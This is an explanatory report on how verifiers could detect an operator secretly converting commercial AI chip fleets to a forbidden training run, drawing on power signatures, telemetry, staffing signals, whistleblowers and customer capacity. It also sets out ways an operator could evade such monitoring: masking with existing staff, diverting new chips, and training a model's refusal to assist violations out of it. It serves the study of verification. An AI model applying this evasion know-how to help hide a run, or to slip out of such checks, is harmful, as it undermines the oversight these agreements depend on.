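# Warning signs that commercial AI computing capacity is being converted to a covert training run

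## How commercial AI capacity is converted to a training run

AI companies build their models and serve them on the same kind of chip. Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a customer. Some proposals for international control of AI would limit training and permit inference, so that people keep the models they already use while nobody builds a much more capable one. A company or state that runs a large fleet of chips (the operator) would then still legally hold the hardware for a forbidden training run. Conversion means moving chips from serving customers or other commercial work to such a run. The verifier is the outside party that tries to establish what the chips are doing. It starts from the operator's declared work, which is what the operator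 says the chips are running.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft agreement of this type. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. (A run's size is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.) Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. A lawful data centre could therefore do some training alongside its inference, and the verifier would have to determine whether it was doing more training than the operator had declared.

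No such agreement is in force as of November 2026, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist. The agreements governments reached that autumn do not restrict training. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a further dialogue, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and President Trump said the same weekend that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November the two countries agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Six American firms signed a one-page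 White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it states no consequences for a firm that ignores it. Even the executive who proposed slowing frontier development concedes that a verifiable US–China limit may be unachievable, Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

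*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. If this is right, verifiers would have to rely on indirect signs in the early years of an agreement.

### A training step and a customer's request

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the model and compare its predictions with the right answers. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so about two thirds of the arithmetic in a training step is work that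 inference never does. Each chip has handled only its share of the work, so the chips then synchronise by exchanging and combining their results before the weights change and the next step begins.

The chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, called the training cadence. The paper's simulation draws the cadence from a range of 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, with computation filling 55 to 80% of each step. These figures are simulation settings rather than measurements from a working data centre, and the cadence of a real run depends on the size of the model, the batch, the chips and the links between them. The cadence also drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating processor or congested cable can slow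 thousands of others for seconds or hours.

Answering a customer's request involves no backward pass. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of heavy arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. During generation, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. The software that runs the model groups many customers' requests into one batch and adds or removes requests at every step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treat token generation as noise spread over a broad band of frequencies, whereas training produces a narrow line. The contrast is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its training time generating text.

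The same chips can handle training and inference because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and inference is, in effect, the forward pass of training on its own. Training also has to hold extra working data in memory for each weight, and it needs fast links among a great many chips. Inference needs far less traffic between chips, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes. A data hall designed only for inference may therefore contain excellent training chips with poor connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this limit as a safeguard, by putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and an outside connection wide enough for text but too narrow for training updates. It also lists inference-only chips among the things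 states would need to start developing early. Ordinary commercial fleets have neither safeguard, so nothing in the chips themselves prevents conversion.

### From the decision to the first step

Durations below without a cited source are rough estimates based on the nature of the work. An operator's starting point matters more than any of these durations.

First, a few people decide to convert the capacity, which may take an afternoon and leave no physical trace. They then need engineers who can split a model across many thousands of chips, as well as people to prepare data and keep the run going when hardware fails. An operator that still employs the people who trained its last model can assemble this team in days, but if it has let them go, recruiting takes weeks or months. Each added member is also another person who knows about the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,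 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

The operator then takes chips from other work. A single server stops accepting requests and finishes those in progress, which takes minutes or at most hours. For 100,000 chips, a fair guess is days to weeks, because the operator must still meet its commitments to customers, unless the fleet already had spare capacity.

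Once the chips are freed, engineers prepare the network that connects them. If the hall was previously used for training, they mainly have to change software settings, which takes hours or days. If it has only been used to serve customers, they may have to install switches and run cable between racks, which takes weeks, plus delivery time for the equipment.

Moving the training data and the checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which a run can continue) can take only hours. For example, if the training text were 200 terabytes and the checkpoint 30 terabytes, a single link carrying 100 gigabits a second would move both in about five hours. Collecting and cleaning the text takes far longer, but much of that work needs no AI chips.

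Starting the run takes only hours, usually after some days of short trials that expose faulty chips and bad settings. The run then occupies its chips for weeks or months, by Shavit's estimate for the large runs of 2023.

Several of these steps can overlap. An operator that already has a team and a former training hall might start training within a week or two of deciding to, while one that has neither might need half a year. The steps that involve people, customers and building work are slow and come before the run. Changes inside the data centre are quick, and most become visible only when the run is close or has begun.

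### How long the run lasts

The length of the run follows from a short formula:

T = C / (N × F × u)

T is the run time in seconds, and C is the size of the run in FLOP. N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice.

The reference case is a fleet with the computing capacity of 1,000,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, and that the covert run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All four numbers are illustrative and describe no particular company. If the operator converts a tenth of the fleet, the chips deliver 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and the run takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. Converting four tenths shortens it to about 36 days. The table adds two smaller runs: 10²⁶ FLOP, the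 size above which a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training, and 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues would set their ban.

| Share of fleet converted | Chips | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | about 4 years | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 145 days | 29 days | 7 hours |
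| 40% | 400,000 | 36 days | 7 days | 1.7 hours |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 14 days | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |

The more chips the operator of the reference fleet diverts to a training run, the sooner the run finishes, but the easier it is to notice. A run on 1% of the chips might pass for ordinary fluctuation, but it would take about four years, and the model could be out of date before it was finished. A run on the whole fleet would take two weeks but cut off every customer.

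The last column shows that a tenth of this fleet could take only several hours to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues. A warning that arrives during so short a run is close to useless, so a verifier enforcing a limit this low has to rely on prior control of the chips. Their draft would require any concentration above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility. By the same formula, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap fits the threshold. The reference run is 500 times larger than the threshold, which gives warning signs time to be useful.

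The reference run takes about 14.5 million chip-days (chips multiplied by days), however the operator splits the work. That equals the whole fleet's output for about two weeks, or 4% of its output for a year. Scher and Thiergart describe a check based on this total. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. For the reference fleet over a year, the operator can show this only if the unexplained share stays below 4%. That is demanding for a fleet of a million chips, because some are always idle, broken or under repair.

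In practice, utilisation tends to fall as more chips have to wait for one another, so four times the chips give somewhat less than four times the speed. The 145-day run would take 193 days at 30% utilisation and 116 days at 50%. F also depends on the number format, because most recent chips calculate faster at lower precision. C counts only the computation still to be done, so an operator may need a smaller run if it starts from a strong existing model, which any company serving customers has.

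### Observers, alarms and the time that remains

In 2023, Shavit proposed an early system for verifying compliance with rules on training, modelled on nuclear inspection. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, so that inspectors could confirm that the declared run had produced the weights in the snapshot. States would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, which makes larger conversions easier to detect. If a tenth of the fleet has taken part, a sample of n chips misses all of the participating chips with probability 0.9ⁿ, so inspectors need to sample 44 chips for a 99% chance of including at least one. If four tenths of the fleet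 has taken part, they need to sample only ten.

The scheme works only if the operator cannot forge the snapshots, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Inspectors would also learn only afterwards whether a forbidden run had taken place in the past few months. With quarterly inspections, a 36-day run could begin and end between two visits.

To detect a conversion in progress, a verifier needs a warning indicator, an observation that is more likely when a conversion is under way than when it is not. The available indicators depend on the observer's vantage point.

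An outside observer can use satellite images, electricity records, job advertisements, customers' experiences and intelligence work without the operator's consent. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show in broad terms how another state is investing in computing and power, but are of limited use for learning what its computers calculate. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger checks.

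An agreed meter at the site, owned by the verifier, gives an observer one stream of power readings. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot tamper with the meter but controls everything behind it, including which jobs run, when they run and what equipment sits between the chips and the meter.

An observer with access to the chips can collect telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari sample nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Telemetry gives far more detail than a single power reading for a whole building, but it requires more trust. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, object that software under the operator's control reads these counters. They test a current probe that belongs to the verifier and clips onto the power supply of one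 chip. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that, where the operator owns the hardware, their results depend on a mechanism in the chip that stops the operator from switching off or falsifying the readings.

Information from staff does not fit neatly into this scheme, because a whistleblower can contact an observer who has no access, while formal interviews need the operator's agreement.

An indicator's detection rate is the share of real conversions in which it fires, and its false-alarm rate is how often it fires when no conversion is taking place. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a conversion. For an indicator that fires in 95% of conversions and at 5% of other sites, that factor is 19. But if one of 200 data centres is converting, the indicator would flag about ten of the others as well, so verifiers would want to combine several indicators.

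Both rates rise or fall together as the verifier changes the threshold for an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set a low threshold and accept more false positives, and a cloud company to set a high one to avoid accusing its own customers. A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows of honest work exceed it. A day has 288 such windows, so a verifier who raised an alarm for every window above the threshold would raise about three false alarms a day at a site doing only honest work. For a full day of observation, they use a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

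The covert run continues while the verifier checks an alarm, so warning time is the time between a confirmed alarm and the end of the run. Signs of preparation, such as a sudden reassignment of engineers, can give a warning time longer than the run itself. For signs that appear only during the run, suppose the verifier can confirm an alarm once 3 million chip-days have gone missing from the reference fleet. The run is then about a fifth complete, whether the conversion is small or large. If a tenth of the fleet is converted, the alarm comes on day 30 and leaves 115 days to respond; if four tenths is converted, it comes in the second week and leaves 29 days.

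## Staff movements and changes in secrecy

Staff changes may be the earliest sign of a conversion, but they are hard to interpret because AI companies constantly hire, move and lose people for ordinary reasons.

### The people a training run needs

A covert run needs training engineers, cluster engineers, a data team and somebody senior to authorise taking chips from paying customers. Contributor lists in model reports give a rough idea of how many people are involved. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the reports on OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lists about 270 people in research and engineering in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and about 465 in a later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). At the small end, *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 authors for a coding model.

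| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | no separate list | about 590, including business staff |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | no separate list | about 320, including business staff |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | 8 | 38 |

These counts are not comparable because each developer decides for itself who counts as a contributor. The GPT-4 count leaves out Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure, and all the lists probably omit people who maintain the data centres. But a covert run could do without many of the people listed, such as those who prepare a model for release. A reasonable but untested guess is that 30 to 100 people would have to know what they were working on if the operator repeated a recipe it had used before.

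Converting a commercial cluster to a covert training run would involve many fewer people than building a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about each type of violation. For an undeclared run on a known cluster, these are the researchers and engineers who do the work, the officials who order it, the specialists who defeat any monitoring, and the staff who manage the cluster. A hidden site adds construction workers, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Conversion uses a building and chips that already exist, so the operator can leave out most of the additional people.

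### What an observer could see, and how early

The timings below are estimates. They assume that the operator makes no special effort to hide the sign.

| Sign | When it would appear | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual hiring of training specialists | up to several months before the run | growth, replacement of leavers |
| New security clearances, or repeated travel to one site | weeks to months before the run | government contracts, maintenance |
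| Transfers between teams | days to weeks before the run | reorganisation, a new product |
| Leaks | any time after the decision, and more likely as the team grows | rumour, a grievance against the employer |
| Researchers who stop publishing or leave public view | months after they change work | commercial secrecy, a new job |

Hiring is the earliest warning sign, but an operator needs to do much of it only if it has lost its training team. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that states use financial intelligence to detect such hiring, along with rentals of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, including monitoring researchers' employment. Security clearances would matter mainly if a state took part in the run, and outsiders would rarely see them. A run also may not require much travel, because engineers can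 manage a cluster remotely.

A halt in publishing is a late warning sign, because papers usually appear months after the work behind them. A team that dropped its research on the day of the decision might go on publishing through much of a 145-day training run and all of a 36-day one.

DeepSeek's published staff lists show how much an outsider can learn from open sources when a company is unusually candid, though an operator with something to hide would stop publishing such lists. DeepSeek puts an asterisk beside the names of people who have left the team. Seven of the nine people with an asterisk in the later report appear without one in the earlier report, and at least six names move from research and engineering to business and compliance. But the research list also grew by about 70% between the two reports, so a team can change a lot just because the company is expanding. Some people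 are listed only by their initials, which makes them harder to follow, and a move between lists may only be a change of label.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Georgy Flyorov made the best-known inference from scientific silence in 1942. He was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium two years earlier. After the German invasion he enlisted, and the military sent him to an air force academy to train as a bomber engineer. According to the Nuclear Museum, he got permission to give a seminar in Kazan, where he argued for restarting the stalled Soviet nuclear work.

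The physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a note on the anniversary of his birth. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had made the work secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

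Flyorov could draw this conclusion because physicists had recently published so much. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* describes papers by Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in the West, and by Flyorov and a colleague in the Soviet Union, on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases for each one it captures, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Flyorov therefore knew who should have been publishing and roughly what they should have found next. It is hard to think of a harmless reason for so many productive authors in one field to stop publishing at once.

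Even so, the same method could have misled a Western physicist, who might have noticed a gap in the Soviet journals and inferred a bomb programme when there was none. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also records that many Soviet fission researchers had joined the army, that the leading institutes had moved east and that fission research had stopped.

The Soviet leadership also had evidence besides silence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts shortly after June 1941, well before Flyorov's letter. According to Scientific Russia, the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project. His inference was correct, but spies supplied the proof, and it is hard to know how much his letter changed.

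Researchers' silence is stronger evidence of a secret programme if they rarely go quiet for other reasons. Suppose nine in ten secret programmes silence their researchers, and one field in twenty goes quiet for some other reason. Silence then multiplies the odds of a secret programme by 18. Leading American AI companies already publish little about how they train their models. If four in five such companies would be silent anyway, silence multiplies the odds by at most 1.25, even if every conversion led to silence. These proportions are invented, but they give a fair idea of how much weaker the sign has become.

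Researchers' silence would be an even weaker warning sign under an agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits some AI research as well as large training runs, so law-abiding researchers would fall silent too. A stronger sign might be training specialists who neither publish nor look for other work while their employer keeps paying them. But the draft still permits smaller runs, so the employer would have a lawful reason to keep some of these specialists.

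### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Verification researchers put more weight on people who know about a run and might disclose it. Scher and colleagues point out that someone working on a secret training run may fear the resulting AI system as much as any outsider. They add that the mere possibility of a report could deter a violation.

Potential whistleblowers need a safe way to contact the verifier. Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary secure messaging may fail if the operator has compromised an employee's computer or if there is a camera in the employee's room. They propose that the operator regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier secures. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the operator could not tell who had reported something. Amazon's cloud division alone has about 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to focus on the staff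 most likely to know about a covert training run. The operator might leave an important person off the list of visitors or send an impostor, so the verifier would compare the list with publication records, social media and the usual size of such teams.

During a visit, the verifier could ask employees to check the parts of the operator's declared work that they know about. An operator can keep its staff in separate groups and tell each group as little as possible, but an engineer who has never heard of a covert run may still notice that the operator has declared the wrong number of chips for a project. Both sides would agree on the questions beforehand to protect trade secrets.

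Paying whistleblowers may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the fines their information helps to secure, and Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million. Because rewards can also attract false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes adding anonymous reporting channels and public declarations by world leaders that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. It also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to find researchers who would join one.

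Interviews can expose a covert run even if nobody wants to report it, because several people who lie about the same work may contradict one another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes also interviewing people close to the researchers. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detection would make interviews more effective, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

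Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's consent, through informants, intercepted communications and computer intrusion. States without strong agencies would have to rely on those that have them. In nuclear inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Similarly, the technical body in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on member states for intelligence and can then carry out a challenge inspection, a visit to a site under suspicion.

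Researchers disagree about how reliable such evidence would be. Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" and cite strong precedent for them. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as "unclear", although they value these methods because states could set them up quickly and without new technology. Neither assessment is based on a test against a state determined to hide a training run. The more cautious rating seems right for conversion, because the operator can choose a small group from people it already employs and trusts.

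### Masking with the existing team

An operator can avoid most of the signs in the table by keeping staff in their current roles. The engineers who serve a large model already know how to split it across chips, keep thousands of machines running and recover from failures. Some may have trained the model themselves. If they take on a covert run alongside their usual duties, the company does not need to hire anyone or change its organisation chart.

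The disguise has drawbacks for the operator. Customers may get worse service while the engineers are busy elsewhere, and people with little experience of large runs will waste more computing time. Colleagues who stay on ordinary work may wonder why they can no longer use familiar machines. An operator that also has to defeat monitoring equipment needs people with rarer skills. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could plausibly identify most of the leading ones and offer them a way to report attempts to recruit them.

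The risk of a leak grows quickly as more people take part in a covert run. If each of n people independently has a probability p of disclosing the run before it ends, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the chance is 18% for 20 people, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. If careful selection and surveillance reduce p to 0.1%, the chance for 100 people falls to about 10%. Nobody knows p, and it would differ greatly between a commercial company and a military project. People in a closely watched group also influence one another, so their decisions are not really independent.

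AI agents could reduce n, the number of people who could disclose the run. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figures are self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the figures do not mean that the company could manage with 26% fewer people. Even if it could, a team of 100 would shrink to 74, and with p, each person's chance of disclosing the run, at 1%, the chance of a disclosure would fall only from 63% to 52%. If agents replaced nine people in ten, it would fall to about 10%.

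Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken checks that depend on staff, but they think some people would remain as leaders, data-centre workers and supervisors of the AI systems. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make current systems refuse to break international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable ones. An operator could try to train the refusal out of its own copy, but the people who did so would also know about the violation.

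## Computing capacity withdrawn from customers

An operator with a training team still needs chips. How easily outsiders notice the withdrawal of those chips depends largely on their previous use, and the leading AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on work other than serving customers.

### How companies divide their computing

The best figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of this and free users for at most another 7%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for at most 44%. Anthropic treats its computing as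 "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

The figures for OpenAI are rougher. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, describes leaked accounts that list $19.18 billion for research and development in 2025 and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue. The cost of revenue is probably largely the cost of running models for customers. Research budgets also pay for things other than chips, but $10.59 billion of the research spending went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing, and that is more than the entire cost of revenue.

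If a limit on training forced a company to stop its large runs, the company would suddenly have a lot of spare capacity. The verifier would expect much of it to reach customers as higher usage limits, lower prices or chips for rent. If little of it did, the verifier would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing. The company might answer that it needed them for permitted research, which would be hard to check from outside.

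### Which chips the operator can take quickly

The timings below are estimates and assume that the operator keeps to its contracts.

| Current use of the chips | Time needed to withdraw them | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own research | hours | researchers who lose their share |
| Its free services | hours | users who reach lower limits |
| Its paid services | hours to days | customers, especially those with a promised level of service |
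| Interruptible rentals | minutes to hours | renters, who expect interruptions |
| On-demand rentals | days to weeks | new renters who find nothing available |
| Reserved rentals | months to years | the renter |

Interruptible rentals are cheap because the provider may reclaim the chips at short notice. On-demand rentals have no fixed term, so the provider can wait for current customers to finish and then refuse new customers. Under a reserved contract, the provider promises a customer a certain capacity for a fixed period.

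Reserved contracts vary widely in how easily either side can leave. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing until 2029, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". He wanted to be able to reclaim the capacity if SpaceX's own demand increased (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*). The original agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so a company that trains its own models could lawfully take back a fleet large enough for the reference run. Outsiders would get three months' warning if either side made the notice public.

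Most of Anthropic's other large contracts run for years, and Anthropic can leave them only if the supplier defaults or fails to deliver. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters estimate, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus, that about 80% of Anthropic's committed spending was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. An observer cannot tell from such payments what the chips are being used for. A company that rents chips to run its own models can also switch them to training without changing any contract.

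Fewer chips are now available on flexible terms. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. An operator that rents out most of its chips on three-year contracts has fewer that it can quietly withdraw.

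### What outsiders can measure

| Trace | Who records it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | market-data firms such as Ornn and SemiAnalysis | often enough to show changes over weeks |
| Availability | brokers and companies looking for chips | whenever they look |
| Usage limits | the company and its users | when the limits change |
| Outages | the provider's status page | continuously |
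| Response speed | anyone who sends timed test requests | as often as they like |
| Retired services, delayed launches | the company and the press | once per event |
| Revenue | the company's accounts | quarterly, if it is listed |

Rental prices are the easiest of these to follow, but they move a lot for ordinary reasons. On Ornn's index, the price of an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in the two months before April 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the price of the B300, a chip of the same generation, fell 24% between mid-October and late November. He also cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026. Because 100,000 chips is only 0.6% of that number, converting that many would probably affect prices too little to be distinguished from larger movements. The effect might still show in the price of a particular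 chip if the operator were one of the few companies renting it out.

### Shortages and reallocations in 2026

Anthropic's customers ran short of capacity in the spring of 2026. Its services failed often from mid-February. In the 90 days to 8 April, the Claude API was available 98.95% of the time, Hindustan Times reports. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime, compared with about 13 minutes under the 99.99% availability that software companies typically promise. In late March, the company began limiting how much customers could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. It also temporarily doubled their allowance outside peak hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

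Rising demand explains most of the limits on customers' use that an outsider might have taken as a sign that Anthropic was moving chips to a training run. The company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. In May, Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reports that it then doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, and *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, by saanyaojha, reports that it removed the peak-hour reductions for subscribers. The limits eased when new chips arrived, which fits the company's explanation that it was short of capacity.

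Yet in the same half-year, at least 66% of Anthropic's computing spending went to training, research and internal use. Customers were short of chips partly because the company was using most of them itself. The limits and outages did not show how it had divided the chips, and outsiders learned this only when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October. A 145-day run that began in March would have ended months earlier.

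Complaints about the quality of answers are even harder to interpret, because a software fault can look the same to a customer as a shortage of chips. Fortune reports that users noticed worse performance from early March, but that Anthropic said it could not reproduce the problem.

OpenAI publicly announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, on 26 April and Sora's developer interface in September. The shutdown was partly meant to free chips for coding and business products based on a new model. But outsiders could learn where the chips would go only from the company and the press, and an operator planning a covert run could give the same explanation.

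Google's internal reallocations were much less visible. Noam Shazeer, a senior researcher on its Gemini models, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's computing capacity in favour of another project. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* adds that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypasses the formal allocation process to move capacity to projects he thinks are important. These details came from people familiar with the matter and became public in October 2026, after Shazeer had left for OpenAI. No customer had lost a service, so outsiders had little else to notice.

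Rental contracts can reveal large movements of computing capacity within weeks, although the reports may conflict. In late November, SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rental prices for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35%. Parekh writes that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips and that SpaceX was already offering them to others. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* says only that Anthropic might not renew. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted more capacity.

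Comparing a company with its competitors can help distinguish a conversion from a general shortage. Anthropic rationed its customers that spring, but The Decoder also reported new limits or charges at GitHub, OpenAI and the coding company Windsurf in March and April. When several companies ration at once, rising demand is the more likely cause. Rationing warrants more scrutiny when a company's competitors have capacity to spare.

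### Losing 10% or 40% of the fleet

Suppose first that the operator of the reference fleet uses all of its million chips to serve customers. OpenAI's growth gives a sense of how quickly demand on such a fleet ordinarily rises. Its interface for businesses and developers handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March, an increase of about 18% a month. At that rate, losing 10% of the fleet would affect customers about as much as new chips arriving nearly three weeks late, and losing 40% would be like a delay of about three months. A company could plausibly blame the smaller shortage on demand, but the larger one would force it to ration all its services severely or close some of them.

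If the operator instead divided its fleet as Anthropic divides its spending, about 270,000 chips would serve paying customers, 70,000 would serve free users and 660,000 would do research and internal work. Taking 100,000 chips from paying customers would cut their capacity by 37%, while taking the same number from research would cut research capacity by 15% and leave customers unaffected. A conversion of 400,000 chips would have to take some from research, because paying customers and free users together would have only about 340,000.

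A company also has a financial reason to take chips from research rather than from customers. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve paying customers, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Research computing brings in no immediate revenue.

A verifier trying to tell a conversion from a surge in demand should look at the total number of tokens served as well as the limits on customers. Customers may run into limits in both cases, but in a surge the company still serves at least as many tokens as before. After a conversion, the total is likely to fall unless more efficient models or new chips make up the difference.

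### New chips that never enter service

The least noticeable way to divert computing capacity is to take new chips before they have served any customer. If the reference fleet doubles every year, it gains 100,000 chips in a little under two months and 400,000 in about six. Customers keep their existing services but wait longer for better ones.

Some companies are growing faster than that. Anthropic's spending on computing increases about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. If capacity grew as fast as spending, either company would add 10% in about a month.

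A verifier could compare the deliveries a company expects with the capacity it puts into service. Orders often become public long before the chips arrive, and Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. But Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told The Wall Street Journal that many announced projects are cancelled or turn out much smaller than planned, so an operator could blame a shortfall on a late building or a missing power connection. That explanation would be believable until somebody visited the site.

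In a commentary in Mint, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, propose that states stop producing chips that can train frontier models but allow chips built only to run approved models. Every chip in a covert training run would then have to come from the existing stock. The professors argue that a large violation would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the operator would have to persuade the world that the chips were being used for something else, such as lucrative inference.

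The paper also concedes that a pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. That census would have to include chips in warehouses and in transit. JPMorgan's estimate for 2026 implies monthly shipments of nearly 1.4 million chips, more than the whole reference fleet. Older chips also become available for training as inference-only chips replace them in serving customers. The paper proposes phasing out the older chips, and a verifier would need to confirm that this happened.

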